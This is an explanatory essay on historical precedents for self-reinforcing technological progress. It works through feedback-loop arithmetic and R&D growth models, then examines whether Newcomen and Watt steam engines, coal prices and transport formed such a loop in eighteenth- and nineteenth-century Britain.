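# Historical precedents for self-reinforcing technological progress

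## What does it mean for progress to reinforce itself?

In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of mines. Coal miners needed such a pump because deep pits fill with groundwater, and they could run it on the mine's own small coal, which had little other use. Draining the mines let them dig more coal, which could fuel more engines.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, takes this arrangement as a model of progress in general. In *The Newcomen steam engine*, on The Roots of Progress, he lists what Newcomen lacked, including good transport, the best metals and any quick way for engineers to learn of each other's improvements. Later technologies supplied these things, some with the help of steam. Crawford concludes that progress is exponential because "every part of it strengthens every other part". Similarly, railways carried the coal and iron used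 to build and run railways, and engineers now design computer chips on computers.

People use "self-reinforcing" to mean two quite different things, and how much of the growth of the last three centuries came from loops like these depends on which meaning we use.

### Help that returns, and growth that speeds up

In a feedback loop, an improvement in a technology helps people improve or produce that same technology. Newcomen's engine was part of such a loop as soon as it drained a coal mine, because it burned coal. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, because it requires the technology's growth rate to rise while no outside input, such as the number of researchers, is growing.

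Growth can reinforce itself without speeding up in percentage terms. In a savings account, interest earns interest, so each year adds more money than the year before, but the account still grows at the same 3% a year. *Why progress was so slow, for so long*, a later book chapter by Crawford, uses this example and distinguishes exponential growth, which has a constant rate, from "super-exponential" growth, in which the rate itself rises. He argues that the world economy has been super-exponential over the long run because growth improves the things that produce it, as when a richer economy pays for more research or better technology makes better scientific instruments. His earlier essay on Newcomen conflated the two ideas, calling progress both exponential and self-accelerating.

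We can't tell what kind of growth feedback loops produce without knowing how strong they are, however many we list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, in a discussion of AI research, that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

### Measuring a loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this. The paper is about AI, but its method works for any technology. The method starts from elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another while other things stay fixed. If a 1% fall in the price of coal lowers the cost of running an engine by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3.

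Loop strength is the product of the elasticities along the loop, and it measures the fraction of an improvement that returns after one trip around. Long loops therefore tend to be weak. For example, a loop with four links of 0.5 each has a strength of about 0.06. If any link is zero, the strength of the whole loop is zero.

Take the engine at the coal mine, with invented round figures. Coal makes up 30% of the cost of running an engine, and engines make up 20% of the cost of coal, so the loop strength is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Now an inventor finds a way to run engines 10% more cheaply. Coal becomes 2% cheaper, since engines are a fifth of its cost. Cheaper coal takes another 0.6% off the original cost of the engine, which makes coal cheaper again by 0.12%, which takes a further 0.036% off the engine. The sum is:

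10% × (1 + 0.06 + 0.06² + …) = 10% ÷ (1 − 0.06) ≈ 10.6%

The loop has added about 0.6 percentage points, but its effect fades, so engines will keep getting cheaper only if people keep inventing. A cost loop of this kind cannot grow without limit. As long as mines pay wages and engines need repairs, both cost shares are below 100% and their product is below one. The calculation also slightly overstates the loop's effect because it assumes that sellers pass on their savings in full. If a mine owner keeps the 2% as profit, the loop stops there.

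The returns are larger across a whole economy, because nearly every industry buys from others. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) puts the share of intermediate goods, which firms use up in making other products, at about half of output. The same arithmetic then gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2, so the total saving is twice the original.

*How production networks amplify economic growth* (McNerney, Savoie and colleagues, 2018) measured something close to this for 35 industries in 40 countries between 1995 and 2009. On average, an industry's own improvements lowered its real price by 1.06% a year, and cheaper inputs from its suppliers lowered it by another 1.65%. The larger figure includes all the savings passed down the supply chain, whether or not the industry's own improvements also lower its suppliers' costs. A bakery gains from cheaper electricity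 even if the power station buys no bread. Feedback loops therefore account for some part of the 1.65%, perhaps a small one.

### When invention feeds invention

Cheaper coal does not by itself make anybody better at designing engines. A more ambitious kind of loop runs through invention, and the equation that economists commonly use for it goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. With a fixed amount of research effort it comes to:

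dA/dt = cA^φ

Here A is the level of the technology (say, the work an engine gets out of a ton of coal), dA/dt is how much A rises each year, and the constant c is the fixed research effort. The exponent φ (phi) is the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to A. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that φ is positive if past discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if the easier discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder.

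Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(φ−1). As A increases, this rate falls if φ is below one, stays constant if φ equals one, and rises if φ is above one. Let c be 0.1 and let A start at 1, so that the technology initially grows by 10% a year in all three cases.

| φ | Growth rate at A = 1 | Growth rate at A = 4 | Growth rate at A = 16 | Years to reach A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
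| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10 |

With φ at 1.5 the formula reaches infinity in year 20. No real technology does that, and some limit will stop it first.

With φ = 0.5, A is rising by 0.2 a year when it reaches 4, up from 0.1 at the start. Inventors get twice as much done with the same effort because they build on earlier inventions, but the growth rate has halved. For any φ between 0 and 1, there is a feedback loop but no self-sustaining acceleration, so the fact that every improvement helps the next one doesn't mean that the growth rate must rise.

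If φ = 1, growth stays steady forever without any increase in research effort. The idea-based growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer and others, assumed this. In a survey of the field, Jones finds little support for the assumption in intuition or evidence. With φ slightly below one, growth would fade, and with φ slightly above one, it would explode. The assumption also implies that growth should keep accelerating as the number of researchers rises. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in five large rich countries rose more than eightfold, but American growth stayed roughly the same.

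Other economists defended steady growth by arguing that new researchers spread out over new products, which keeps the research effort per product constant. Jones argues that this only replaces one exact condition with another, because the number of products would have to grow exactly in step with population.

In practice, it is hard to tell from a few decades of data whether φ is equal to 1 or slightly below it. At φ = 0.95, for example, a technology that starts out growing by 10% a year is still growing by about 7% a year after it has improved a thousandfold.

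### Why steady progress can need growing effort

If φ is below one, how can a technology grow at a steady rate for decades? Somebody has to keep adding researchers. Write R for research effort and let it vary:

dA/dt = R^λ A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to research effort. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The growth rate is now R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ), and the bottom of that fraction gets bigger as the technology improves. To keep the growth rate constant, the top has to grow equally fast, which gives:

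g = λn ÷ (1 − φ)

where g is the growth rate of the technology and n is the growth rate of research effort. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, holding growth at 10% takes research effort that grows by 5% a year. By the time A reaches 4, the research bill has doubled. Economists call this diminishing returns to research, the tendency for each further improvement to need more research effort than the last.

Steady exponential progress can therefore depend on a large increase in research effort. The standard example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that chip density grew by about 35% a year while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, or six or seven per cent a year over four or five decades. If λ is 1, those numbers put φ at about 0.8. For the American economy as a whole, he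 estimates φ at about −2, which would mean that past discoveries have made new ones harder to find even in absolute terms. The gap between the two estimates suggests that one technology's φ should not be assumed to hold for another.

### Several loops at once, and why they weaken

Most technologies are part of more than one loop. Cunningham and colleagues add φ to the strength of every loop that runs through another technology, then check whether the total exceeds one. Suppose φ for steam engines is 0.5, a 1% improvement in engines makes machine tools (the machines that cut and bore metal) 0.4% better, and a 1% improvement in machine tools raises the yearly improvement in engines by 0.5%. The loop through machine tools adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total is 0.7, so growth still fades, but more slowly than it would without that loop. With rough numbers, the same test puts AI below the threshold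 for now, though its loops seem to be getting stronger.

Technological progress can also reinforce itself by raising output, which pays for further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers this effect together with the ways one technology helps another, and compares their combined strength with diminishing returns.

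Any of these elasticities can change, and progress can itself weaken a loop, as the mine example shows. If engineers halve the coal an engine burns, coal falls from 30% of the engine's running cost to about 18%, and engines make up a slightly smaller share of the cost of coal. The loop strength therefore falls from 0.06 to about 0.03.

Bottlenecks similarly slow progress. A bottleneck is a necessary input that does not improve, which limits what improving the other inputs can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary steps whose costs add up. When both steps cost the same, a 1% improvement in one improves the whole by 0.5%. Once that step is nine times as efficient as the other, a further 1% improvement in it improves the whole by only 0.1%. Ceilings also limit progress, since a process that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.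 Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to have "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the easy part is done. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes the broader claim that accelerating growth is, in practice, always part of an S-curve, which steepens and then flattens as physical limits approach.

### Measuring what a technology was worth

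A technology's economic importance is distinct from the strength of its feedback loop. Some technologies matter mainly for what they make possible elsewhere. A general-purpose technology has much room for improvement, many uses, and many other inventions that work together with it. The usual examples are steam, electricity and computers. Much of the value of such a technology comes as spillovers, which are benefits to people or industries that did not pay for it.

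Economists commonly measure this in two ways. One is growth accounting, which Jones traces to Robert Solow's work of 1957. It divides economic growth into the parts due to labour, to each kind of capital and to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, hours worked by 1% and capital by 4%, and that wages take 70% of income and capital 30%. Labour then accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1.2. The remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity. Because this figure is a remainder, it includes better organisation and any errors in the other figures as well as technical progress.

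Social saving is the extra cost of doing the same work with the older technology. If steam engines drain a district's mines for £10,000 a year and horses would cost £25,000, the social saving is £15,000. This figure can be too high, because without engines the owners would have abandoned the deepest seams rather than pay for horses to drain them. It can also be too low, because it leaves out spillovers.

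Neither number detects a loop. A machine can save a country a fortune every year and do nothing to bring about a better machine.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence about a cost loop is in the account books, which show how much of an engine's running cost went on coal, how much of a mine's cost went on engines, and whether the pithead price (the price of coal at the mine, before transport and taxes) fell when engines arrived. If either share was tiny, the loop was weak, even if the machinery was impressive.

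The clearest sign of a strong research loop would be a growth rate that rises while research effort stays flat. This is rare, partly because successful technologies attract researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes an indirect test for a technology that might one day do its own research, which is whether the technology has grown faster than its research inputs. If research effort rose one for one with the technology, growth would speed up whenever λ ÷ (1 − φ) was above one, and by the formula for g, that fraction equals g ÷ n. Chips pass easily, with growth of 35% against 6% or 7% for research inputs. But the test assumes that the technology supplies all the research effort, and a chip that speeds up one part of chip design supplies far less.

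A loop has broken when one technology keeps improving but the thing it used to help does not. Sometimes the effect reverses. Technology and wealth once allowed populations to grow, and more people meant more inventors. In *Flywheels of progress*, also on The Roots of Progress, Crawford suggests that this loop may have reversed in the 20th century, when wealth and education lowered birth rates.

If two quantities rise together, that is only weak evidence that they reinforce each other. The number of steam engines and the output of coal, for example, could both have risen mainly because a growing population wanted more heat. Better evidence comes from comparing mines that had engines with similar mines that did not, or from comparing a single mine's costs before and after its owner bought an engine.

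## Did steam pumping make coal cheaper?

Rain soaks into the ground and fills the cracks in the rock up to a level called the water table. Water seeps constantly into any mine dug below that level. On a hillside, miners could dig a sloping tunnel to drain the water into the valley. Below the valley floor, they had to lift it, usually with horses or a waterwheel. The work grew with depth, since raising a ton of water 60 metres takes twice the energy of raising it 30.

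Flooding limited English mines to a depth of about 50 metres, according to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution?*, which follows the historian E. A. Wrigley. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, quoted on the British industrial history website Grace's Guide, gives depths of 50 to 100 yards (46 to 91 metres), so some mines evidently went deeper. Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump, but by Smiles's account it could raise water only about 29 metres. Miners could have stacked several pumps in one shaft, but at great expense and with a constant danger of explosion.

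### A wasteful engine in the right place

Newcomen's engine had a heavy beam that rocked like a seesaw. A piston hung from one end inside an upright cylinder with an open top, and pump rods hung from the other end down the mine shaft.

The pump rods were heavier than the piston, so between strokes the beam tipped towards the mine and raised the piston to the top of the cylinder, while steam from a boiler filled the space beneath it. One valve then shut off the steam, and another let in a jet of cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and the other end of the beam rose, lifting the rods and a load of water. Fresh steam then ended the vacuum, and the rods sank back for the next stroke. The beam also worked the valves, which The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Steam Engine* ranks second in importance only to the water jet.

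Atmospheric pressure therefore lifted the water. The atmosphere presses on a piston two feet across with a force of about three tons, although a real engine got less because the vacuum was never complete. The builder could lengthen the rods to reach deeper water.

The engine's great fault was that it burned vast quantities of coal. Technics History's *The Triumvirate* (2021) attributes this to the need to reheat the cylinder on every cycle. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to heat the metal again before it could fill the space.

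An engine's fuel consumption mattered much less at a coal mine than elsewhere. *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (Allen 2023) compiles coal prices from towns across England. In the 1690s a ton cost 5 shillings at Newcastle and 54 shillings at Hitchin, north of London. An engine that burned 1,000 tons a year would have cost £250 a year to fuel at Newcastle and £2,700 at Hitchin. An engine at a coal mine burned the mine's own small coal, with no transport to pay for.

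### Where owners put up engines

The historians Kanefsky and Robey compiled a list of every eighteenth-century British steam engine they could trace. The list records when each engine was built but not how long it was used, can count an engine twice if its owner moved it, and omits small engines that left no records. It is still the best available evidence of how steam power spread.

Builders put up about a hundred Newcomen engines before the patent expired in 1733, although the patent holders charged royalties of up to £350 a year. The engines first became established in the Midlands coalfields. A tin mine in Cornwall probably had one as early as 1710, two years before the usual date for Newcomen's invention, but other Cornish mines did not adopt the engine until the 1720s. Cornwall's coal came by sea from South Wales and was heavily taxed on the way. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*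 puts the tax on one engine's coal at nearly £350 a year.

After 1733 local craftsmen built most of the engines. Ironworks in Shropshire used them to help their waterwheels in dry weather, and engines spread through the Scottish coalfields from about 1760. Adoption was slow, and a county took an estimated 68 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual number of Newcomen engines. A shortage of skill was one constraint, and until the early 1780s only four ironworks in Britain could supply cast-iron cylinders.

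The price of coal was another factor. Among the 41 counties with known coal prices, each extra shilling per ton was associated with 0.7 fewer new Newcomen engines between 1775 and 1800. Across all 84 counties, those where coal cost more than about 14 shillings a ton had about six fewer new Newcomen engines than otherwise similar counties with cheap coal. For James Watt's engine, which burned much less coal, the gap was between three and four engines. This smaller gap suggests that fuel costs mattered. Cheap coal and flooded coal mines tend to occur in the same places, which could produce this pattern even if owners ignored fuel costs, but the comparison accounts for how much coal each county mined.

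Cheap coal did, then, encourage people to build engines. For the loop to close, the engines also had to make coal cheaper.

### What happened to the price of coal

*Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* uses prices, wages and more than 200 mining leases that Clark and Jacks collected from the north-east of England, which supplied London with nearly all its coal. It concludes that coal output grew mainly because demand grew, not because mining techniques improved. The paper is a draft of *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007), which starts forty years earlier and reaches the same conclusion. The figures below come from the draft, and some are slightly inconsistent with each other.

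Between the 1740s and the 1860s, annual coal output grew about twelvefold. The price of a ton of coal in London fell from 23 shillings to 21, while other prices rose by 57%. In 1860s money, coal therefore fell from 36 shillings to 21, which Clark and Jacks describe as nearly a halving.

Near the mines, by contrast, the price of coal rose from 4.7 shillings to 10.7, an increase of about 46% after adjusting for general inflation. Clark and Jacks call this increase moderate. Some of their prices come from the port of Newcastle rather than the pits, so the series only approximates the price at the pithead.

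| Decade | Price near the pit (shillings a ton) | Coal cutter's estimated daily wage (pence) | Mining productivity (1860s = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1740s | 4.7 | 17.5 | 93 |
| 1760s | 6.2 | 20.9 | 84 |
| 1790s | 6.7 | 27.0 | 97 |
| 1840s | 8.5 | 47.2 | 110 |
| 1860s | 10.7 | 58.6 | 100 |

Coal prices could rise even if mining improved, because wages were rising too. Clark and Jacks therefore compared the price of coal with the cost of everything that went into mining it, including labour, fodder for the horses, timber, capital and rent. Between the 1740s and the 1860s, the cost of these inputs rose 146%, while the price of coal near the pit rose 129%. By the 1860s, mines must have been getting about 7% more coal from the same inputs.

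That is very little for 120 years. The draft's text gives a rise of about 10% between the 1760s and the 1860s, or 0.10% a year, but its table implies 18%, or 0.17% a year. Starting from the 1740s lowers the rate to 0.06%. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a post on the blog Soft Machines that discusses the 1700–1869 version, reports that version's result as no growth at all. All of these rates are far below the 3.1% a year that Clark and Jacks give for cotton textiles, and well below the 0.55% they quote for the whole economy.

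### Easy coal, or better mining?

All these productivity figures rest on the assumption that the coal seams of the 1860s were as easy to work as those of the 1740s. If miners had used up the best coal and were digging deeper and thinner seams, they would have needed better techniques just to keep costs level. For this reason, Clark and Jacks accept that their estimate is a lower bound.

Two different histories could have produced the same coal prices and output, so those figures alone are not enough to determine which one happened. In the first, the tools of the 1740s could already mine plenty of coal at nearly the same cost. A shallow seam might cost 5 shillings a ton to work and a deep one 5.5, so output could have grown whenever enough people wanted more coal. In the second, the deep seam would have cost 15 shillings a ton with the old tools, and a century of better pumps, shafts and ventilation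 brought that down to 5.5.

Clark and Jacks looked for an answer in mineral rents, the payments that mine operators made to landowners for each ton of coal they took. A landowner can leave the coal in the ground and lease it later. Suppose a shallow seam costs 4.5 shillings a ton to work and the coal sells for 5, which leaves half a shilling for rent. Everyone expects that in twenty years only deep coal will remain, at a cost of 8 shillings a ton. The price will then be at least 8 shillings, and the shallow seam will earn a rent of at least 3.5 shillings, seven times as much. Money invested at 4.5% a year grows only 2.4-fold in that time, so the landowner does better to wait. If many landowners wait, coal becomes scarce today and its price rises until leasing pays as well as waiting. In this example, that happens when the rent reaches about 1.5 shillings. So if people expect coal to become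 expensive, rents should already be high.

Clark and Jacks assumed in their simulation that with unchanged techniques the cost of mining would reach 23 shillings a ton within forty years. Rents in the 1740s should then have been about 3.5 shillings a ton, but leases from that decade averaged 0.32 shillings. Rents also varied fairly little between seams, which suggests that no group of landowners held coal that was far cheaper to mine than the rest.

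Payments between mine owners also suggest that they did not expect coal to become much more valuable. To keep prices up, an alliance of owners called the Grand Allies paid competitors to leave their mines idle. It paid £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to keep one colliery near the Tyne out of production. An owner who expected a large rise in the coal's value would have waited to mine it without being paid.

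This evidence is clever but inconclusive, because the simulation assumes that landowners expected mining techniques to stay the same. Landowners who expected better techniques would also have expected coal to stay cheap, and would also have leased their seams at low rents. Low rents show that people did not fear a steep rise in the price of coal, but not whether that was because they expected techniques to improve.

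The starting date is also a problem, because by the 1740s miners had been using Newcomen's engine for about thirty years. If the engine had already made deep coal almost as cheap to mine as shallow coal, landowners would have had little reason to hold out for high rents. Clark and Jacks would then be measuring what happened after the pump had already had much of its effect on mining costs.

The historian Michael Flinn took the opposite view from Clark and Jacks. In a passage they quote, he attributes the supply of coal at steady or falling real prices to "an unceasing flow of technical advances" and complains that historians have underrated them. On his account, miners in the north-east had largely worked out the shallow seams by the 1740s. Deeper shafts cost more to dig, drain and ventilate, and miners had to raise the coal further. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz also argues that Europe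 could not have exploited its coal without technical expertise. Wrigley's depth limit supports both historians, because owners could not mine a flooded seam, whatever price the coal would have fetched.

The evidence on rents makes it hard to believe that only constant invention averted a crisis. But it is compatible with a more modest version of Flinn's argument, in which steady small improvements roughly offset the extra cost of mining deeper. Soft Machines suggests this explanation for the flat productivity figures.

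### How much fuel could the loop save?

Mine accounts give a firmer limit on how much coal producers could save by using more efficient pumping engines. Clark and Jacks estimate that the coal burned for pumping and the coal given to miners as part of their pay together made up about 6% of the cost of mining. If coal cost 10 shillings a ton to mine, a pump that needed no fuel would save at most 0.6 shillings a ton, and one that halved fuel use would save at most 0.3.

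The same figure implies a loop strength of at most 0.06, so the loop adds at most about 6% to any saving miners make in other ways. The share ranged from nearly 8% in the north-east in the early nineteenth century to under 4% for Britain in 1871.

Labour was the bottleneck. Mining wages made up 42% of the cost. Steam pumps mechanised drainage but left the most expensive job, cutting coal with a pick, much as it was. Coal cutters' wages more than tripled between the 1740s and the 1860s. Soft Machines notes that British miners still cut some coal by hand in the middle of the twentieth century, and the Economics Observatory reports that coal mines employed more than 7% of working-age men in 1900.

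However, the saving on fuel is a poor guide to what the pump itself was worth. A hypothetical town that has run out of shallow coal can buy coal from another district at 8 shillings a ton, or drain a deep seam nearby and mine it for 5 shillings a ton, including 0.3 shillings for the engine's fuel. The pump saves the town 3 shillings a ton, while a pump that needed no fuel would save only another 0.3. Making the seam reachable is therefore worth ten times as much to the town as even the largest possible gain in engine efficiency.

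Nobody has a good measure of the second benefit for the eighteenth century. Measuring it would require knowing what the coal from the drained seams would have cost without steam, which depends on whether horses or waterwheels could have drained them, or whether other pits could have expanded. The benefit was probably large at some deep collieries and close to zero at shallow ones. It also does not repeat in the way a feedback loop requires, because an owner who has drained a seam gains little by draining it better, and the next big gain has to wait for a deeper seam and a stronger pump.

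### What made coal cheaper in London

If coal became more expensive near the pits but cheaper in London, the savings must have come from somewhere between the pits and London. Allen accepts that mining productivity grew little, but argues that consumers cared about the delivered price, and that transport often cost several times as much as the coal itself.

To measure transport costs, Allen took coal prices from dozens of towns at each of three dates, around 1695, around 1795 and in 1842. Allen identified the mines that supplied each town and how many kilometres the coal travelled by sea, river, canal and road, then estimated the costs per kilometre that best explained the price differences. The method accounts for at least 85% of the variation between towns at each date. In 1842, moving a ton of coal one kilometre cost 0.017 shillings by sea and 0.184 by road. The 576-kilometre voyage from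 Newcastle to London therefore cost about as much as 53 kilometres by wagon.

After allowing for changes in wages and other input prices, Allen finds that the productivity of coal transport grew by 0.7% a year between 1695 and 1842, and by 1.7% a year after 1795. By 1842 carriers needed only about a third of the resources they would have needed in 1695 to move the same coal. Allen credits 42% of the improvement to road haulage, 36% to shipping, 16% to canals and 6% to rivers. The gains came from better roads and wagons, sailing ships and horse-drawn barges. Railways came later, and none of these improvements depended much on steam.

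Allen estimates that moving England's coal in 1842 cost £5.9 million, counting only the canals' running costs. Had wagons carried the canals' share, it would have cost £7.7 million, so the canals produced a social saving of about £1.7 million a year. That figure leaves out the cost of digging the canals, on the grounds that nobody could have put the money to another use once a canal existed.

Taxes were the other large cost. In the 1790s coal arriving in London was taxed at about 7 shillings a ton, more than the price of coal at the pit. Parliament abolished these taxes in 1831, and in Allen's estimates the extra cost of landing coal in London had disappeared by 1842. This saving for Londoners had nothing to do with technology.

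Some savings never reached the customer. From 1770 the mine owners of the Tyne and Wear agreed to limit their sales to London. Allen estimates that in 1842 coal cost 5.2 shillings at the pit and 11.8 at the riverside wharves where ships loaded it for London, and treats most of the gap as the owners' monopoly profit. Clark and Jacks cite several studies concluding that these agreements generally failed, and Allen mentions another that found much smaller effects, so the size of that profit is disputed. The owners' political power is easier to document. When Parliament authorised a canal from the Midlands to London, the owners got it to cap the canal's coal shipments to the Thames at 50,000 tons a year, when more than two million tons arrived by sea.

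A cartel weakens a feedback loop when it keeps savings as profit instead of lowering prices. But this cartel can't explain the high pithead prices of the 1860s, because competition from the railways was about to break its agreement when Allen's figures end.

### How much did coal matter to the Industrial Revolution?

Coal could have been essential to Britain's growth even if steam pumping did little to cut the price of coal. Historians have argued about this for decades, and the two sides often measure different things.

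Wrigley and Pomeranz stress the limits of an economy that gets its fuel from plants. Land that grows firewood can't grow food, so the supply of heat depends on how much land people can spare. The Economics Observatory quotes an estimate that if woodland had covered half of Britain and supplied only the iron industry, ironworks could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. With coal, they were making 2.5 million tonnes a year by 1850.

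Clark and Jacks reply that Britain could have bought what it lacked. If England had imported all its coal, with shipping costs equal to those from Newcastle to London, the extra expense would have been about 3.9% of national income. They also consider a Europe with no usable coal. Growing enough wood in England to heat its homes in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres, almost as much as all the country's farmland, but forests around the Baltic and in eastern Canada could have supplied the wood. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of at most 2% of national income. If industry had kept using as much energy, its fuel would have cost at least another 4% of national income, but they think the iron industry would more probably have settled elsewhere.

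They admit that this last exercise is speculative. It estimates what the England of the 1860s, with its wealth and its shipping, would have paid for wood. Soft Machines objects that England had become rich partly by using cheap coal, so its wealth by then already reflected coal's contribution. The calculation also leaves out spillovers, such as inventions that people made only because they had cheap fuel to experiment with. But nobody has shown how large those spillovers were, and it would be easy to credit coal with inventions that didn't depend on it.

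Evidence from cities suggests a larger role for coal. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) compared the growth of European cities between 1300 and 1900. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750, but substantially faster afterwards. People might have looked harder for coal near towns that were already growing, so Fernihough and O'Rourke used the location of ancient rock layers in which coal tends to form, which towns could not influence. The result is strong evidence that coal affected where growth happened, but weaker evidence that it raised total growth, because cities near coal could have grown partly by drawing industry away from other places.

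Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz, in *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, find that the switch from wood to coal sharply changed population growth in English counties between 1086 and 1750. Most of that period came before the steam engine.

Soft Machines quotes an estimate by the energy historian Vaclav Smil that steam engines burned only about a tenth of England's coal in 1800. Most of the rest provided heat for warming houses, brewing beer, boiling salt and soap, firing bricks and pottery, and smelting iron. English coal use had been growing by roughly 1.7% a year since 1560, and coal had overtaken firewood by the early seventeenth century. Steam pumps may have sustained that growth as miners ran out of shallow coal, but the growth began a century and a half before Newcomen's engine.

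## What made steam engines better?

In 1769 the average Newcomen engine burned about 30 lb of coal to supply one horsepower for one hour. By the early twentieth century an efficient steam engine needed about 2 lb. Steam pumping did little to lower the price of coal, but coal, iron and steam power could still have formed a feedback loop if they helped people build better engines.

### From 30 lb to 2 lb

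*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts coal consumption per horsepower at about 30 lb for Newcomen engines, 12.5 lb for Watt's engine, 5 lb for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 lb for the very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth. The paper gives these figures per year, evidently a slip for per hour, since even an engine that wasted nothing would burn 30 lb of coal in about five days at one horsepower.

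Engineers at the time measured efficiency by an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed about 84 lb. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour, so an engine with a duty of 10 million burned about a fifth of a bushel, or 17 lb, per horsepower-hour. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari 2004) gathers duties from many sources, and the table converts some of them to pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The Cornish figures are based on Welsh coal, which weighed about 94 lb a bushel.

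| Pumping engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour (lb) | Share of the coal's energy turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Newcomen engine, 1769 | 5.6 | 30 | 0.8% |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 18 | 1.4% |
| Watt's early engines | 18 | 9 | 2.7% |
| Watt's established design | 26 | 6.5 | 3.9% |
| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | 50 | 3.7 | 7% |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | 100 | 1.9 | 13% |

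The two sets of figures agree on Newcomen's engine but not on Watt's. The duties describe pumping engines at mines, whereas Crafts's 12.5 lb is close to what textile mills burned. Estimates for Lancashire mill engines in the 1830s and early 1840s range from 10.5 to 15 lb. A mill engine had to turn machinery smoothly, was often smaller than a mine's pumping engine, and usually ran on cheap coal, so its owner had less reason to maintain it. So 12.5 lb is reasonable for a low-pressure engine in a mill, and 6.5 lb for a good one at a mine.

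The best Cornish pumps had already reached about 2 lb around sixty years before the date Crafts gives for that figure. Their reported duties are slightly too high, because the inspectors calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps. Most tests found that this overstated the water raised by 4% to 10%, too little to change the comparison.

A fifteenfold saving over about 135 years averages 2% a year. Crafts observes that the age of steam had no equivalent to Moore's law.

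### Keeping the cylinder hot

The first large saving in coal came from better proportions and needed no new principle. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton measured the engines around Newcastle, then built an experimental engine at his house and changed one part at a time. He drew up a table of the best proportions for engines of each size. His engine of 1772 burned about 40% less coal than the average engine of 1769.

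James Watt, who made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, became interested in fuel use while repairing a model of a Newcomen engine. He began with small changes, such as a wooden cylinder and a carefully measured jet of cold water. These experiments showed him that small changes would not be enough, because a Newcomen engine could not both save fuel and deliver full power. To save fuel, he had to keep the cylinder hot between strokes. But water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum, so in a hot cylinder some of the water from the jet turned to steam, spoiled the vacuum and weakened the stroke.

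In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, the condenser. A valve let steam out of the cylinder into the condenser, where a jet of water turned it back into liquid, so the cylinder stayed hot while the condenser stayed cold. A pump removed the water and any air that had leaked in. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam, instead of the atmosphere, to push the piston down, so that cold air no longer touched the inside of the cylinder. In its established form, his engine burned about a third as much coal as Smeaton's.

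Watt got the idea for his engine from a model and a series of experiments, and cheap coal had little to do with it. Building the engine at full size took him until 1776.

### Iron for engines, engines for iron

Newcomen's builders could tolerate a badly shaped cylinder because they sealed the gaps with a leather disc fixed to the piston and a layer of water on top. Water on top of Watt's piston would have cooled the cylinder he was trying to keep hot, so he needed a piston that fitted closely all the way down. Nuvolari attributes the long delay mainly to the accuracy the valves and cylinder required.

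The ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied the cylinder, using a boring mill he developed in 1774. The mill held its cutting bar firmly at both ends, so the cutter followed a straight line instead of following the unevenness of the rough casting. One of the first two full-size Watt engines then went to Wilkinson's works, where it helped him make iron by blowing air into a blast furnace. According to *The Steam Revolution*, he also received an early version of Watt's rotary engine in 1783, to work a hammer.

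The boring mill's importance is easy to exaggerate. The economist F. M. Scherer, whom Nuvolari quotes, argues that Watt could have accepted a water seal and still had at least moderate success, because the condenser would have saved plenty of fuel even with some heat loss. Skill in boring cylinders also owed a good deal to cannon-making, so governments that wanted guns had paid for part of its development.

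The iron also became cheaper. A typical blast furnace of the early eighteenth century made about 300 tons a season and needed some six square miles of woodland to supply its charcoal. Raw coal could not replace charcoal because its sulphur spoiled the iron. Abraham Darby, who leased a furnace at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire in 1708, used coke, which is coal baked to drive off many of its impurities. He was lucky that the local coal was low in sulphur. Coke-smelted iron also suited the pots he wanted to cast because it flowed well into moulds, although it was poor material for wrought iron, the tougher kind that smiths could hammer into shape.

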